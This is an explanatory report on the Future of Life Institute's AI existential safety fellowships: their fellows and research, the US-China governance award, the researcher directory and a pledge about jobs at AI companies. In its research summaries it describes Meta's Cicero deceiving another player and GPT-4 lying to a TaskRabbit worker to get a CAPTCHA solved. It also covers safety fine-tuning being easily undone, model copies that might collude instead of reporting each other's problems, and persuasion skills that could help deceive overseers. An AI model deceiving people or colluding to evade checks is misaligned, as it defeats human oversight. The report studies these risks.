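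The fellowship may have had more effect on what they worked on. Jenner had planned to develop alignment techniques and ended up studying a chess network, while Anwar went from reinforcement learning to a research agenda for language models. A student paid from a professor's project grant might have found it harder to change course. But both also had money from Open Philanthropy, which let its fellows study anything in AI, so it isn't possible to say which funder gave them that freedom.

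A better test would compare how many fellows and how many narrowly rejected applicants were still working on existential safety several years later. Almost 100 people applied in the first round, so FLI has the names it would need, but it doesn't seem to have published such a comparison. With only eight PhD fellows in the class, even a careful comparison could detect only a very large effect.

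## Fellows from 2023 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose nine technical fellows in 2022 but only twelve over the next four years. The table follows FLI's current lists, with each fellow's institution in brackets. It includes a separate programme that opened in 2024, described on FLI's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships* page.

| Class | PhD fellows | Postdoctoral fellows | US-China governance fellows |
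|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Eight | Nisan Stiennon (UC Berkeley) | None |
| 2023 | Caspar Oesterheld (Carnegie Mellon), Kayo Yin (UC Berkeley) | Peter S. Park (MIT) | None |
| 2024 | Luke Bailey (Stanford), Angira Sharma (Oxford) | Ekdeep Singh Lubana (none listed), Nandi Schoots (Oxford) | None |
| 2025 | Samyak Jain (UC Berkeley), Jared Moore (Stanford) | None | Kayla Blomquist (Oxford), John Ferguson (Cambridge), Ruofei Wang (Southern Denmark) |
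| 2026 | Yawen Duan (Oxford), Lisa Thiergart (Oxford), Joie Zhang (Washington) | None | Oskar Galeev (Johns Hopkins), Kristy Loke (King's College London) |

### The technical fellows

Stiennon, the first postdoc, held his fellowship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He was already well known in the field. At OpenAI, he was first author of *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which helped establish the training method whose weaknesses three of the PhD fellows later surveyed.

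Park worked in the Tegmark Lab at MIT, according to *Peter S. Park*, his profile on The Conversation. Tegmark is FLI's president, so FLI was paying for a researcher in its president's group. Tegmark was an obvious host for someone worried about AI, and an outside panel had chosen the first class of fellows. But a charity that funds its president's lab ought to explain who made the decision, and FLI doesn't do so where it lists Park.

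Oesterheld has finished his doctorate and joined Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, according to *Caspar Oesterheld* by MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. He now works on how well models reason about questions whose answers nobody can verify, often with the AI company Anthropic.

Yin is interested in the inner workings of language models and in language models for signed languages, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Kayo Yin* profile. The first interest fits FLI's definition more easily. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), she and her advisor Jacob Steinhardt studied how models pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Some attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the same text and copy what followed it. Others hold a compact representation of the task. Yin and Steinhardt disabled each kind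 in 12 language models and found that performance depended mainly on the heads that represent the task, especially in larger models. Many of those heads had been copying heads earlier in training.

This could help an overseer identify the task a model has inferred. Software for signed languages is useful to deaf people but doesn't obviously reduce existential risk, so fellows can evidently work on other projects too.

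Bailey and Sharma both study robustness, the hardest borderline case in FLI's definition. Bailey works on training algorithms and the theory of how models fail, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Luke Bailey* profile. Sharma wants models to keep up with people's changing goals and to behave reliably in new conditions. The Future of Life Institute's *Angira Sharma* profile links her work to "long-term existential threats", a connection FLI asks applicants to make.

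Bailey credits a Stanford Graduate Fellowship as well as FLI on his personal website, *Luke Bailey*. As with the five shared awards of 2022, another funder had also picked him, so he would probably have done a PhD without FLI.

The class of 2026 includes people with much more experience, such as Lisa Thiergart, who runs Security Level 5, a laboratory she founded to help AI companies protect their most important systems from the best-resourced government hackers. According to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart*, her team produced the first standard for this level of security, and more than 100 specialists have contributed to the work. The team is building mock data centres and hopes to chart a technical path to secure ones by 2028. It wants American AI companies to be able to put the protection in place one to three months after deciding they want it, according to the University of Oxford's *Lisa Thiergart*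 page.

Thiergart's subject fits FLI's definition well, since the definition includes protecting advanced AI from cyberattacks. An attacker who could secretly alter a powerful model might undo all its developers' safety work. FLI can't have brought her into the field, because she had already led a research team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations. She had also helped to develop activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal numbers as it runs.

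Duan had also worked in the field for some time. According to MATS, his research at the Safe AI Forum covers how to set limits on acceptable risk and how to monitor AI agents after release. He previously led work at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, on an AI risk management framework developed with Shanghai AI Lab.

### Yawen Duan's two classes

An earlier version of the Future of Life Institute's PhD list put Duan in the class of 2023, at Cambridge, but the current list puts him in the class of 2026, at Oxford. The institute doesn't seem to have explained the change.

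According to his Future of Life Institute profile, Yawen Duan earned a master's degree at Cambridge, then worked at Concordia AI, and is now a doctoral student at Oxford. So he may have won a fellowship in 2023 for a PhD at Cambridge, postponed it, and taken it up at Oxford three years later. Or he may have begun at Cambridge, left, and won a second award. It is also possible that one of the lists was wrong.

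Knowing Duan's class year would settle whether FLI could have supported Duan's part in the 2023 alignment survey, which FLI lists among its results. If Duan belongs to the class of 2023, that class had three PhD fellows and the class of 2026 had two.

FLI removed nobody between these two versions of the list. It added Thiergart and Zhang and moved Duan. It could still have removed someone from an earlier version, and people who declined an offer would probably never have appeared. FLI can also be slow to add names. Its *US-China AI Governance Fellows* index dates the profiles of the 2025 governance fellows to 19 January 2026. The last postdoctoral call closed that same month, so the list may have no postdocs for 2026 because FLI chose nobody or because it hasn't added them yet.

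### Cooperation between similar agents

Oesterheld studies how to keep interactions safe when AI agents have conflicting objectives, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Caspar Oesterheld* profile. He wrote *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023) with Johannes Treutlein, a 2022 fellow, and three others. The paper deals with the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which players are tempted to free-ride, as in the public goods game.

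In one version of the game, each player has 1 and can either keep it or give it up, in which case the other player receives G, a number greater than 1. Each player ends up with G if both give, but only 1 if both keep. Keeping is better by 1 whatever the other player does, so standard game theory predicts that both will keep when they play only once.

Earlier research had shown that computer programs can escape this trap if they can read each other's code. A program can then cooperate with those that will cooperate in return and refuse the rest. Companies are unlikely to reveal so much about their systems, so Oesterheld and colleagues let each agent see only a single number measuring how different the other agent is from itself. They proved that, with a suitable measure, this allows the same cooperative outcomes as full access to the code.

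For example, suppose each agent chooses a threshold and cooperates only if the difference it observes is no greater than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two agents' thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. If both choose a threshold of 1, the gap is 0, so the observed difference never exceeds 1. They always cooperate, and each earns G.

Now suppose one agent tries to cheat by lowering its threshold by a small amount e. The true difference rises to e. The other agent cooperates with probability 1 − e, and the cheat cooperates with probability 1 − 2e. The cheat keeps its 1 more often but receives G less often, so on average it earns

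G(1 − e) + 2e = G − e(G − 2)

This is less than G whenever G is more than 2. For instance, if G = 3 and e = 0.1, the cheating agent earns 2.9 instead of 3. An agent that becomes slightly more selfish also becomes slightly less similar to its partner, so the partner cooperates less. If G is between 1 and 2, the agent earns more by cheating, even though both agents would do better by cooperating than by keeping.

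Agents may not learn to cooperate even when cooperation is possible, because two agents that always keep their money are also in equilibrium. In experiments with neural networks, Oesterheld and colleagues first trained each network to cooperate with copies of itself and to defect against random opponents. After this training, the networks could learn to cooperate when they took turns learning the best response to each other.

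The paper fits FLI's definition as a formalism, provided that it helps to predict or prevent catastrophes. It plausibly does, because many copies of one AI model, or close relatives of it, may soon negotiate with each other on behalf of different people, and a breakdown in talks between powerful systems could be very damaging. However, people wouldn't always want similar systems to cooperate. If a company uses one copy of a model to check another's work, it needs the checker to report problems, but two copies that recognise their similarity might protect each other instead.

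FLI can take little credit for the central idea, since Oesterheld and colleagues released a first version in November 2022, before his class began.

### A survey of deception

Park was the lead author of *AI Deception*, the survey mentioned earlier for its account of Pan's text adventures. *AI Deception* defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in order to achieve something other than the truth. Under this definition, a system deceives people if its behaviour regularly misleads them in ways that help it reach a goal, whatever is going on inside it. This avoids the argument about whether an AI system can have intentions.

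Their most detailed case is Cicero, which Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players make alliances and often break them. Cicero finished in the top 10% of players who played more than one game in an online league. Meta had tried to make it largely honest. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to trick England. It promised to help England if anyone invaded the North Sea, then told Germany that England believed it.

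The survey also covers GPT-4's exchange with a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. Testers asked GPT-4 to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight. The testers gave it the task and some help, but GPT-4 invented the excuse itself.

Some of these cases are stronger evidence than others. Lying is part of Diplomacy, so an AI system trained to win at it would likely learn to lie. Cicero's lying is worrying mainly because its developers tried to make it honest and failed. The GPT-4 case is closer to ordinary life but is a single conversation under test conditions. Park and colleagues collected striking examples instead of a representative sample, so their survey shows that training can produce deception but not how often it does.

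The survey recommends strict regulation of AI systems capable of deception, laws requiring companies to disclose when people are dealing with a bot, and more research on detecting deception. It fits the analysis part of FLI's definition because it explains how deceptive systems could escape human control. It also discusses fraud and election interference, which are smaller harms. Unlike Oesterheld's paper, it came out in the year its author became a fellow. Even so, FLI lists no results for any of its postdocs.

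### What fine-tuning leaves behind

Developers usually make a language model safe by fine-tuning it after its main training. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (November 2023), Jain and Lubana worked with Robert Kirk and five other researchers to investigate whether fine-tuning removes an ability or only stops the model from using it.

The question is difficult to answer for a large commercial model because nobody knows exactly how it does anything, so the researchers used small models and artificial tasks. In one task, the model read a string of letters and counted how often a particular letter appeared. They then fine-tuned it on a different task, such as counting another letter, until it seemed to have lost the first ability.

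To look for the lost ability, they removed small parts of the network to see whether the old behaviour returned, trained probes to detect whether the model still calculated the old answer internally, and retrained the model on the original task to see how quickly it recovered. If fine-tuning had erased the ability, the model should have needed about as much retraining as one that had never learned it.

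Fine-tuning rarely changed a model's underlying ability. It tended to add what the researchers called a wrapper, a small change that altered how the model used its existing abilities. A few steps of further training could bring the old ability back. The researchers had written the internal programs of some of the models themselves, so they knew what to look for. They found similar behaviour in models trained on simple children's stories and then fine-tuned not to write plot twists.

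A wrapper may be enough while a model stays unchanged, but a business that later fine-tunes the model for a harmless purpose could accidentally undo the protection. The evidence comes from small models with narrow abilities, and large models may store dangerous knowledge differently. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a model's refusal to do something as proof that it can't do it.

This is close to the existential concern that Jain described in *Samyak Jain*, an earlier Future of Life Institute (FLI) profile. He worried that a superintelligent system might learn "extremely dangerous capabilities" and conceal them in normal situations. The wrapper experiments fit FLI's sentence on interpretability because they help an overseer judge what a model might do in circumstances that haven't yet arisen. They involve no deliberate concealment, though, since the ability was hidden only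 because of how people had trained the models.

Neither Lubana nor Jain was a fellow when the paper came out, so the Future of Life Institute (FLI) didn't pay for it. Lubana joined the class of 2024. Jain joined the class of 2025, after an internship in the Cambridge laboratory of David Krueger, who co-wrote the paper. According to his later FLI profile, Jain studies what enables neural networks to generalise at Berkeley, where Dawn Song and Stuart Russell advise him.

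### Persuasion and theory of mind

Moore studies the social abilities of language models, including their use of theory of mind and their tendency to deceive, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Jared Moore* profile. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else knows, believes and wants. Researchers often test it by telling a story and asking what one of the characters thinks. A model might answer correctly but be unable to use such knowledge in a conversation.

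In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), Moore and colleagues used an active test of theory of mind, in which a human or a model had to persuade another player, the target, to choose a particular proposal. To succeed, the persuader had to find out what the target wanted and already knew, then decide which information would change the target's choice.

For example, suppose the target is choosing between two plans, cares mainly about cost, and doesn't know that the second plan is cheaper. A persuader who favours the second plan should first ask what matters to the target and then mention the price, rather than praise the plan's other merits, which would achieve nothing.

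Humans did 11% better than o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model (p = 0.006). In a comparison condition, the researchers told the persuader the target's preferences at the start, so the task still required planning but very little theory of mind. In that condition, o1-preview did better than the humans. Its weakness was apparently in finding out what the target wanted, and Moore and colleagues suggested that people know to ask without being told.

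OpenAI released o1-preview in 2024, so the result is poor evidence about what current models can do. The method will stay useful for longer because researchers can run the same test on later models. The comparison between conditions is also useful because a model that learned to ask the right questions would already have the planning ability it needed.

The test fits FLI's definition because it measures a dangerous property. An AI system could deceive its overseers more easily if it could tell what they believed and which information to withhold. But teachers and doctors need the same ability, and research that only improved it would count as increasing general competence.

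Moore also tests models in therapy, according to Stanford University's *Jared Moore* page. A chatbot that gives a vulnerable person bad advice can do terrible harm without threatening humanity, so this work would need a separate argument to fit FLI's definition of existential safety. In FLI's *Jared Moore* profile, he said his interest in existential safety covers both "rogue agents" and the "everyday havoc" caused by systems that people don't understand. He evidently sees these as related problems, but FLI treats them separately when it decides what to fund.

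### The US-China governance fellowship

The fellowship in US-China AI governance pays for research on how the two countries could reduce the risks of competing over AI. Its published financial terms match those of the technical PhD award, and its last call closed on the same day. The Future of Life Institute doesn't list the employment pledge among the fellowship's conditions.

The US-China AI governance fellowship seems to have had Buterin's name at first. The University of Vienna advertised it as the "Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in US-China AI governance collaboration". The rest of the university's sentence matches FLI's wording exactly, including an accidental repetition of "AI", so the university probably copied an earlier version of FLI's text. FLI now leaves out Buterin's name for this award but keeps it for the technical ones.

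FLI has two research priorities for these fellows. One is how global governance could prevent a race in which countries neglect safety to build advanced AI first. Fellows might examine why earlier cooperation between great powers succeeded. FLI cites a study by Jeffrey Ding, who found that strong contacts between scientists influenced whether the United States shared nuclear safety technology with its rivals.

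Fellows could also ask whether AI is particularly hard to control by treaty. FLI cites Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argued that arms control is difficult when military and civilian technology look alike. Inspectors who see too little will miss cheating, but those who see enough to catch it may also learn secrets that make the inspected country less safe. An inspector can count missile silos from a distance, but may need access to a company's most valuable software to find out what a data centre is doing.

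The other priority is how the two countries already cooperate and where they could cooperate more. This includes comparing their approaches to managing AI risk and working out which arrangements would suit them, from informal norms and technical standards to treaties and new institutions. Fellows can also study how other countries could reduce the danger.

Technical and governance fellows can work on different parts of the same problem. If governments agreed to limit the training of very powerful models, a technical fellow might develop a way to detect a forbidden training run, and a governance fellow might study whether the Chinese and US governments would let inspectors use it. Some work relates to both fields. Thiergart's former team studied ways to verify international agreements, and Duan works on both technical tests and coordination between China and other countries.

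FLI also allows governance research to address less severe harms. Its governance priorities mention risks from competition but don't require them to be existential, and they don't exclude smaller catastrophes. Ruofei Wang studies US-China military AI governance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Ruofei Wang* profile, and she doesn't have to show that a military accident could permanently destroy humanity's potential.

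Governance research can be far from machine learning. The Oxford Internet Institute's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowship* page describes a project on how the United States, China and other countries seek status through AI. The page doesn't name the student, but the project is almost certainly Blomquist's, because she is the only governance fellow whom FLI lists at Oxford. The project began in October 2025 and will run until April 2028.

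The project draws on constructivism, a theory of international relations in which a country's interests depend partly on shared ideas about what it is and how it should behave. On this view, a government may want a leading AI industry because leading countries are supposed to have one, not just because AI makes the country richer or stronger. The dissertation compares countries at different levels of an emerging AI hierarchy and examines what they do publicly, at home and abroad, to gain prestige.

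This matters for safety because the two motives may require different agreements. If China and the United States are racing because each fears the other's weapons, reliable inspections might reassure them. If they are also racing for prestige, inspections won't be enough, and a treaty may need to give both governments another way to look like leaders. The motives are hard to tell apart because a government that builds an enormous data centre could want security, income or admiration, and in speeches it will probably mention whichever sounds best. Expensive actions that bring prestige but little practical advantage would be the most convincing evidence that a government cares about status.

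### Universities and class sizes

The table counts all 26 fellows by their current listing, so it lists Jin at the University of Toronto, where she is now an assistant professor, although she was at the Max Planck Institute when she won the award.

| Institution | PhD | Postdoctoral | Governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Oxford | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Stanford | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
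| MIT | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Cambridge | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Seven others, one each | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| None listed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Oxford has replaced Berkeley as the most common choice. All five of Oxford's fellows came after the class of 2022, which included five of Berkeley's seven. FLI set no geographic limits, but every technical fellow with a listed institution is now at a university in North America or Europe. Some came from further away, such as Jain, who took his earlier degrees in India.

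FLI doesn't seem to have explained publicly why the classes shrank after 2022. Open Philanthropy's help accounts for some of the difference, because it paid half the cost of five of the eight PhD fellows in 2022. FLI therefore paid the equivalent of about five and a half full awards that year, still more than twice as many as it made in 2023.

FLI may also have wanted to limit the number of students it was supporting at once. PhD funding lasts five years, so the total can grow even when each class is small. If every fellow had used the full five years, FLI would have supported eight PhD students in 2022, ten in 2023, twelve in 2024, fourteen in 2025 and seventeen in 2026. A constant budget would have required small classes after a large first one. But FLI's likely spending on fellows was far below the $25 million it had announced for grants, so it probably could have afforded more fellows.

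Perhaps there were fewer good candidates, or more of them turned FLI down. The reviewer who praised the PhD applications thought FLI could expand without lowering its standards, but didn't say which year's applications they had read. Jones gave the number of applications for the first class, but FLI doesn't appear to have published that number for any later class, or how many offers it made. Without both numbers, it is impossible to tell whether the change came from FLI or from the applicants.

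## Workshops and the wider research community

After 2022 FLI chose only two or three PhD fellows a year, and some of them worked an ocean apart, so they could easily have finished their doctorates without meeting. In the first call, FLI promised to invite fellows to workshops with other researchers, and in the last it offered "virtual and in-person events". *Welcome to Apply*, a notice about the autumn 2023 call, gives the fellowship's main purpose as "to nurture a cohort of rising star researchers", which suggests that FLI considered the meetings important as well as the funding.

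### Events for fellows

FLI has published very little about these events. According to its *2022 Annual Report* (2023), the first fellows had "opportunities" to meet each other and other AI researchers. For the following year, the *2023 Annual Report* (2025) mentions "numerous opportunities" to gather online and in person. Neither report gives a date, place, programme or attendance figure. FLI doesn't seem to have published attendance figures or an evaluation elsewhere, so it isn't clear whether the annual workshop took place every year.

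FLI described other events in detail. In the newsletter that introduced the first fellows, Jones reported that FLI's Richard Mallah had co-organised an AI safety workshop in Vienna on 24 and 25 July 2022, and named three of the speakers. The workshop was part of a large AI conference, and Jones didn't connect it with the fellowships.

The budget also gives little information about the workshops. In 2022, FLI spent $4.4 million on its own activities, including about $132,000 (3%) on events of all kinds. That could pay for a good workshop for nine fellows and their guests, but it presumably also covered public events, such as an evening in New York about nuclear winter. FLI may also have paid for fellows' meetings out of its grants, which the $4.4 million excludes.

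### A directory of researchers

Fellows also become members of the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s AI Existential Safety Community. Professors and other researchers who work on AI existential safety can apply to join, and FLI reviews applications three times a year. The community has a public directory that lists members' research interests and academic contact details, and FLI recommends it to fellowship applicants who need a mentor.

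Suppose a student in Poland wants to study deception in language models, but all the professors she knows work on medical imaging. She could search published papers for a possible advisor, but many researchers study interpretability or robustness without any interest in the risk of human extinction. The professors in FLI's directory volunteered to be listed as caring about existential safety. She can write to those whose interests match hers and ask whether they have a place for her and would confirm their support to FLI.

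A profile on the faculty list doesn't mean that the member is offering a place. Some members, such as a law professor and a lecturer at an observatory, are unlikely to supervise a machine-learning thesis. Profiles can also be out of date, so a student should check where members work before writing to them. In October 2026, one profile still gave a member's post as "Associate Professor from 2025".

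In April 2024 the Future of Life Institute's directory listed 34 faculty members and 50 other researchers. By October 2026 it listed 64 faculty members at 49 institutions. The table shows where these faculty members work and where the technical PhD fellows held their awards, with Jin counted in Germany, where she won hers.

| Region | Faculty members in the directory | Technical PhD fellows |
|---|---|---|
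| United States | 36 | 11 |
| United Kingdom | 11 | 4 |
| Rest of Europe | 7 | 2 |
| Canada | 6 | 0 |
| Australia | 4 | 0 |
| Elsewhere | 0 | 0 |

This list has no advisors in Asia, Africa or Latin America, but it could help a student there find one abroad. The list of other researchers covers more regions and includes people in Hong Kong and India, who might at least be able to suggest whom to approach.

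Only seven of the directory's 49 institutions have had a technical PhD fellow. Many of the professors joined after April 2024, when FLI was making very few awards, so they had little chance to host one. But there is little sign that the directory has spread fellows more widely. Several of the fellows' known advisors and hosts are on it, including Steinhardt and Russell at Berkeley, Krueger at Cambridge and Tegmark at MIT, but a student interested in AI safety would have heard of all four anyway.

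Professors have a financial reason to join, because FLI advertises membership as a way to get "free funding" for their students and postdocs through the Buterin Fellowships. This probably attracts some who are only mildly interested in existential risk. It may still be useful, since those with a good student could become more interested. However, FLI can't offer this benefit while it isn't taking applications.

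The community's stated purpose is also a little confusing. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) introduces the community on its *Fellowships* page by arguing that the way to a safer future is "not to impede the development of this new technology" but to support safety research. Yet in March 2023 FLI published an open letter, signed by more than 33,000 people, calling for a pause in advanced AI development. The introduction may be old, and anyone who joined because of it could be surprised by what FLI now campaigns for.

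### Money for visits

Under the 2025 terms, members could also apply to the Future of Life Institute for up to $3,000 a year to visit other members or attend events about AI existential safety. The institute promised to fund every suitable trip unless that would send too many people to the same event. Members normally paid first and claimed the money back, but they could ask for other arrangements if this was a burden.

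For someone far from other researchers, $3,000 covers roughly one trip. A student in Brisbane who paid $1,600 to fly to California, $150 a night for a room and $60 a day for food could stay for six days. A student in London could visit Oxford and Cambridge many times for the same amount.

FLI wanted only people without other travel funding to apply. Buterin Fellows already had a $10,000 research fund that they could spend on travel, so the scheme was mainly useful to community members who weren't fellows.

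### What participants said

Public testimony about the fellowship is scarce, and most of it is early. Chen and Jin recommended the fellowship to other students on two forums on 13 and 14 October 2022, a few months after FLI chose them. They volunteered to advertise it, which suggests they were happy with it. But they couldn't yet have known whether it would help them over a five-year doctorate, and they may not yet have attended an annual workshop.

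Pablo Antonio Moreno Casares, the reviewer who praised the PhD applications, gave a fuller account of the community in a post on 11 December 2022 under the name PabloAMC. He was then finishing a doctorate in quantum algorithms in Madrid and hoped to move into AI safety. He wrote that before FLI set up its directory, the only lists of academics interested in AI safety were some spreadsheets that were hard to find and didn't make clear what problems people worked on, or even whether they wanted to be known for it.

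He also thought that a public list of professors made AI safety look like a respectable academic subject, and that the community reduced the disadvantage of living far from its main centres. For example, without FLI he would probably not have met Victor Veitch, a professor at the University of Chicago, with whom he applied for a couple of postdoctoral grants.

This is the best public example of the community doing what FLI hoped, because it names two people on different continents and something they did together. But their contact didn't lead to a career in AI safety for Moreno. He postponed the plan and now develops quantum algorithms for chemistry at the company Xanadu, according to his website. He still names AI as an area where he expects to find significant opportunities to do good.

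### Could FLI have funded more people?

Moreno Casares suggested expanding the programme while he was reviewing applications for the class of 2023, after the PhD deadline of 15 November. FLI instead chose three PhD fellows from that call (Duan, Oesterheld and Yin), down from eight the year before.

His post makes it less likely that the class shrank because good applicants were scarce. Almost 100 people applied for the PhD and postdoctoral awards in the first round. If about as many applied in the second, and even a quarter of them were outstanding, FLI had around 25 such candidates for the four fellowships it awarded.

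He probably saw only a small part of the pool, though. In the first round FLI had 25 reviewers, so if three of them read each application, each reviewer would have read about

100 × 3 / 25 = 12

applications. "Most" of twelve could be seven. He was also a doctoral student in another field, and his post recommended FLI as a possible place to donate.

Even if he was right about the average application, a larger programme would have to draw on the people just below FLI's cutoff. A reviewer can call both the third-best and the twentieth-best applicant outstanding and still expect much more from the third-best. FLI would need to compare the scores of the last people it funded with those of the first people it rejected. It presumably has those scores but doesn't seem to have published them.

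Expansion would also require more supervisors. Most of the applications he read came from a handful of universities. If five such universities each had three suitable professors who could take one new student a year, they would have room for only 15 new students annually, including those with other funding. FLI could get past this limit by placing fellows at other universities, perhaps with the other professors in its directory.

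If good students elsewhere hadn't heard of the fellowship or had nobody to help them apply, FLI could have found more of them by advertising it and advising applicants. But perhaps few students elsewhere had the training to do this research yet, in which case FLI would have had to wait for other universities to start teaching it, or help them start.

Berkeley and Oxford account for nine of the 17 technical PhD fellows, but this can't settle the question, because many students apply from one university to study at another. A reviewer could also see where the fellows came from, which a list of winners mostly doesn't show.

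FLI could learn more by comparing the success rates of applicants from more and less famous universities. If few people applied from less famous universities but were just as likely to win, poor publicity would be a good explanation. If many applied and hardly any won, the shortage of training would look more serious, although reviewers might also have put more trust in letters from professors they knew. With so few winners each year, FLI would have to combine several years of applications to see a difference.

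### What a community could add

A doctoral student at Berkeley can learn a great deal about AI safety from casual conversation. She may hear at lunch that another group has tried her idea and failed, or that a professor is looking for someone to run experiments. A student whose department has nobody else in the field may spend six months finding out that the same idea doesn't work. She may also struggle to get useful criticism, because her advisor knows the methods but not the arguments about existential risk.

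An annual workshop could help if it led to regular contact afterwards. The student might find someone willing to read drafts, or spend a week with another group and start a paper there. She would also meet people who could later write her a reference. Attendance figures alone wouldn't show any of this, since people can attend without staying in touch.

New collaborations would be better evidence. Among the eight PhD fellows in the class of 2022 there are

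8 × 7 / 2 = 28

possible pairs. By 2024 at least eight of these pairs had appeared together as authors, thanks to the survey of human feedback that three fellows helped write and the research agenda that involved four. That is a lot for students at several different universities.

But the two papers had more than 70 authorships between them, and large surveys draw people from across a field. Four of the eight fellows were at Berkeley and could have met there anyway. Oesterheld and Treutlein released the first version of their paper on cooperation before Oesterheld's fellowship class began, and Jain and Lubana wrote their paper on fine-tuning before either became a fellow. People in a small field find collaborators without a funder's help, and FLI then selects some of them as fellows.

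A fair test would be to count how many pairs of fellows who had never worked together did so over the next few years, and to make the same count for applicants whom FLI narrowly rejected. If the community reduces isolation, the difference should be largest for fellows from universities without an AI safety group.

FLI already has some of the records it would need. It knows who applied and presumably who came to its events. It also required members who received travel money to send a short account of each trip and any resulting material, such as slides or a workshop's website. It would take almost no effort to ask those travellers a year later whether they were still working with the people they had visited.

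## The pledge about jobs at AI companies

The companies that build the most powerful AI models hire safety researchers and can pay them far more than universities do, so a Buterin Fellow who finishes a doctorate may well get an offer. Some time after the early calls for applications, FLI added a condition to the fellowships that makes such an offer much less attractive.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) publishes the pledge on its page for PhD fellows and uses the same wording for postdocs. New fellows first confirm that they know FLI considers it "a net negative for humanity" when a fellow leaves for a company that is racing to build AGI or ASI and is "not pushing for strong binding AI regulation". This includes leaving for a job on a safety team. AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and ASI, artificial superintelligence,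 would do it far better.

She then agrees to donate half her gross pay each month, including half of any stock options or bonuses, if she takes a job at such a company within two years of completing the fellowship. She and FLI have to agree on the charity. The pledge names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

Fellows must be aware of FLI's opinion but don't have to share it. The promise still begins "I therefore agree", as if it followed from being aware of the opinion. A student who thinks FLI is wrong about safety teams can sign honestly, but if she breaks the promise, she owes the same money as a student who agrees with FLI.

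### When FLI added it

FLI doesn't give a date for the pledge, but the pledge names Google DeepMind, which Google formed in April 2023, and xAI, which Elon Musk announced that July. FLI took applications for the class of 2023 in autumn 2022, so the pledge in its present form came too late for that class. The terms of the autumn 2023 call, as posted in *AI Existential Safety Fellowships*, cover the stipend, research fund, workshops and application fees, and don't seem to include a promise about jobs.

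The pledge probably applied to the call that closed on 21 November 2025. It appears on the page for that call, and FLI has not opened another since. FLI would have had little reason to write a condition for future winners just as it stopped choosing any. But the page also says the call is closed and announces the 2026 pause, so FLI edited it after the deadline and may have added the pledge then. Research Connect's notice about the call doesn't mention the pledge, though a short notice could easily omit a condition.

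### What half of gross pay means

Suppose a fellow joins one of the companies on a salary of $400,000, with no stock or bonus. Half of that is $200,000 a year, or about $16,667 a month. Assume for simplicity that she pays a flat 35% tax on her taxable income. How much she has left depends on whether she can deduct the gift.

| | Donation | Tax | Left for the fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | $0 | $140,000 | $260,000 |
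| Half of gross pay, gift deductible | $200,000 | $70,000 | $130,000 |
| Half of gross pay, gift not deductible | $200,000 | $140,000 | $60,000 |

If the gift is fully deductible, she keeps half of what she would otherwise have taken home. If it isn't, she pays tax on money she has given away. With a salary S and a tax rate t, she is then left with

S(1 − t) − S/2 = S(½ − t)

which is nothing at all when tax takes half her pay. Had FLI written "net" instead of "gross", she would keep at least $130,000 in either case, and the charity would get less.

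American taxpayers can deduct gifts to qualifying American charities, within limits, but usually not gifts to foreign charities or to groups that mainly lobby. The fellow's choice of charity could therefore make a difference of $70,000 a year in take-home pay. By comparison, a professor earning $150,000 would take home $97,500 at the same tax rate. The fellow would take home $32,500 more than that with the deduction and $37,500 less without it.

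Stock is harder to divide because its price moves. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. According to the AFP report *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (The Standard, 2026), the company was worth $1.5 trillion at the offering price and $1.3 trillion at the close that day. Shares worth $600,000 at the offering price would have fallen to about $520,000. A fellow who owed half the original value would give away $300,000 and keep $220,000, whereas one who owed half the shares would split the loss equally with the charity. The pledge's phrase "half of any stock options" fits the second reading better. But employees often can't transfer options, so the fellow might have to buy the shares first.

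### What the wording leaves open

The pledge doesn't specify when the payments stop. Suppose the fellow earning $400,000 joins a company one month before her two-year period ends and stays for ten years. If the payments stop when the period ends, she owes about $16,667. If they continue for as long as she has the job, she owes $2 million. If she had started a month or two later, she would owe nothing under either interpretation.

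The pledge is also unclear about fellows who leave early. The two years run from "completing" the fellowship, so, read literally, a student who drops out in her third year to join OpenAI would keep her whole salary, although she would have owed part of it had she finished. FLI can hardly have intended this, and would presumably count the fellowship as complete when the funding stops. Summer internships at AI companies, which are common among machine-learning students, also take place before completion.

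An internship is clearly a job, but other arrangements are less clear. Anthropic, for example, runs a safety fellowship that provides funding and mentors to researchers working on questions the company considers a high priority. A former Buterin Fellow who joined it would be taking Anthropic's money and helping with its research, perhaps without becoming an employee.

The pledge covers "any such company", so the five companies it names are only examples. FLI doesn't say who decides whether another company counts, though presumably FLI does, because the pledge refers to its own assessment. It also doesn't say whether one of the five could come off the list by changing its behaviour. The list includes Google DeepMind but not Google, so an engineering job on Google Maps probably wouldn't break the pledge, though a job designing Google's AI chips might.

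FLI's page doesn't mention a penalty for breaking the pledge or any way of checking what former fellows earn. A promise made in return for a fellowship can be a binding contract, and fellows may sign fuller terms than FLI has published. But California, home to much of the AI industry, voids most agreements that restrain people from doing lawful work. A fellow there could argue that losing half her pay is such a restraint, and FLI could reply that she remains free to take the job. Even with a good case, FLI might not want to sue a young safety researcher over her choice of employer. In practice, FLI probably relies on fellows to keep the pledge voluntarily.

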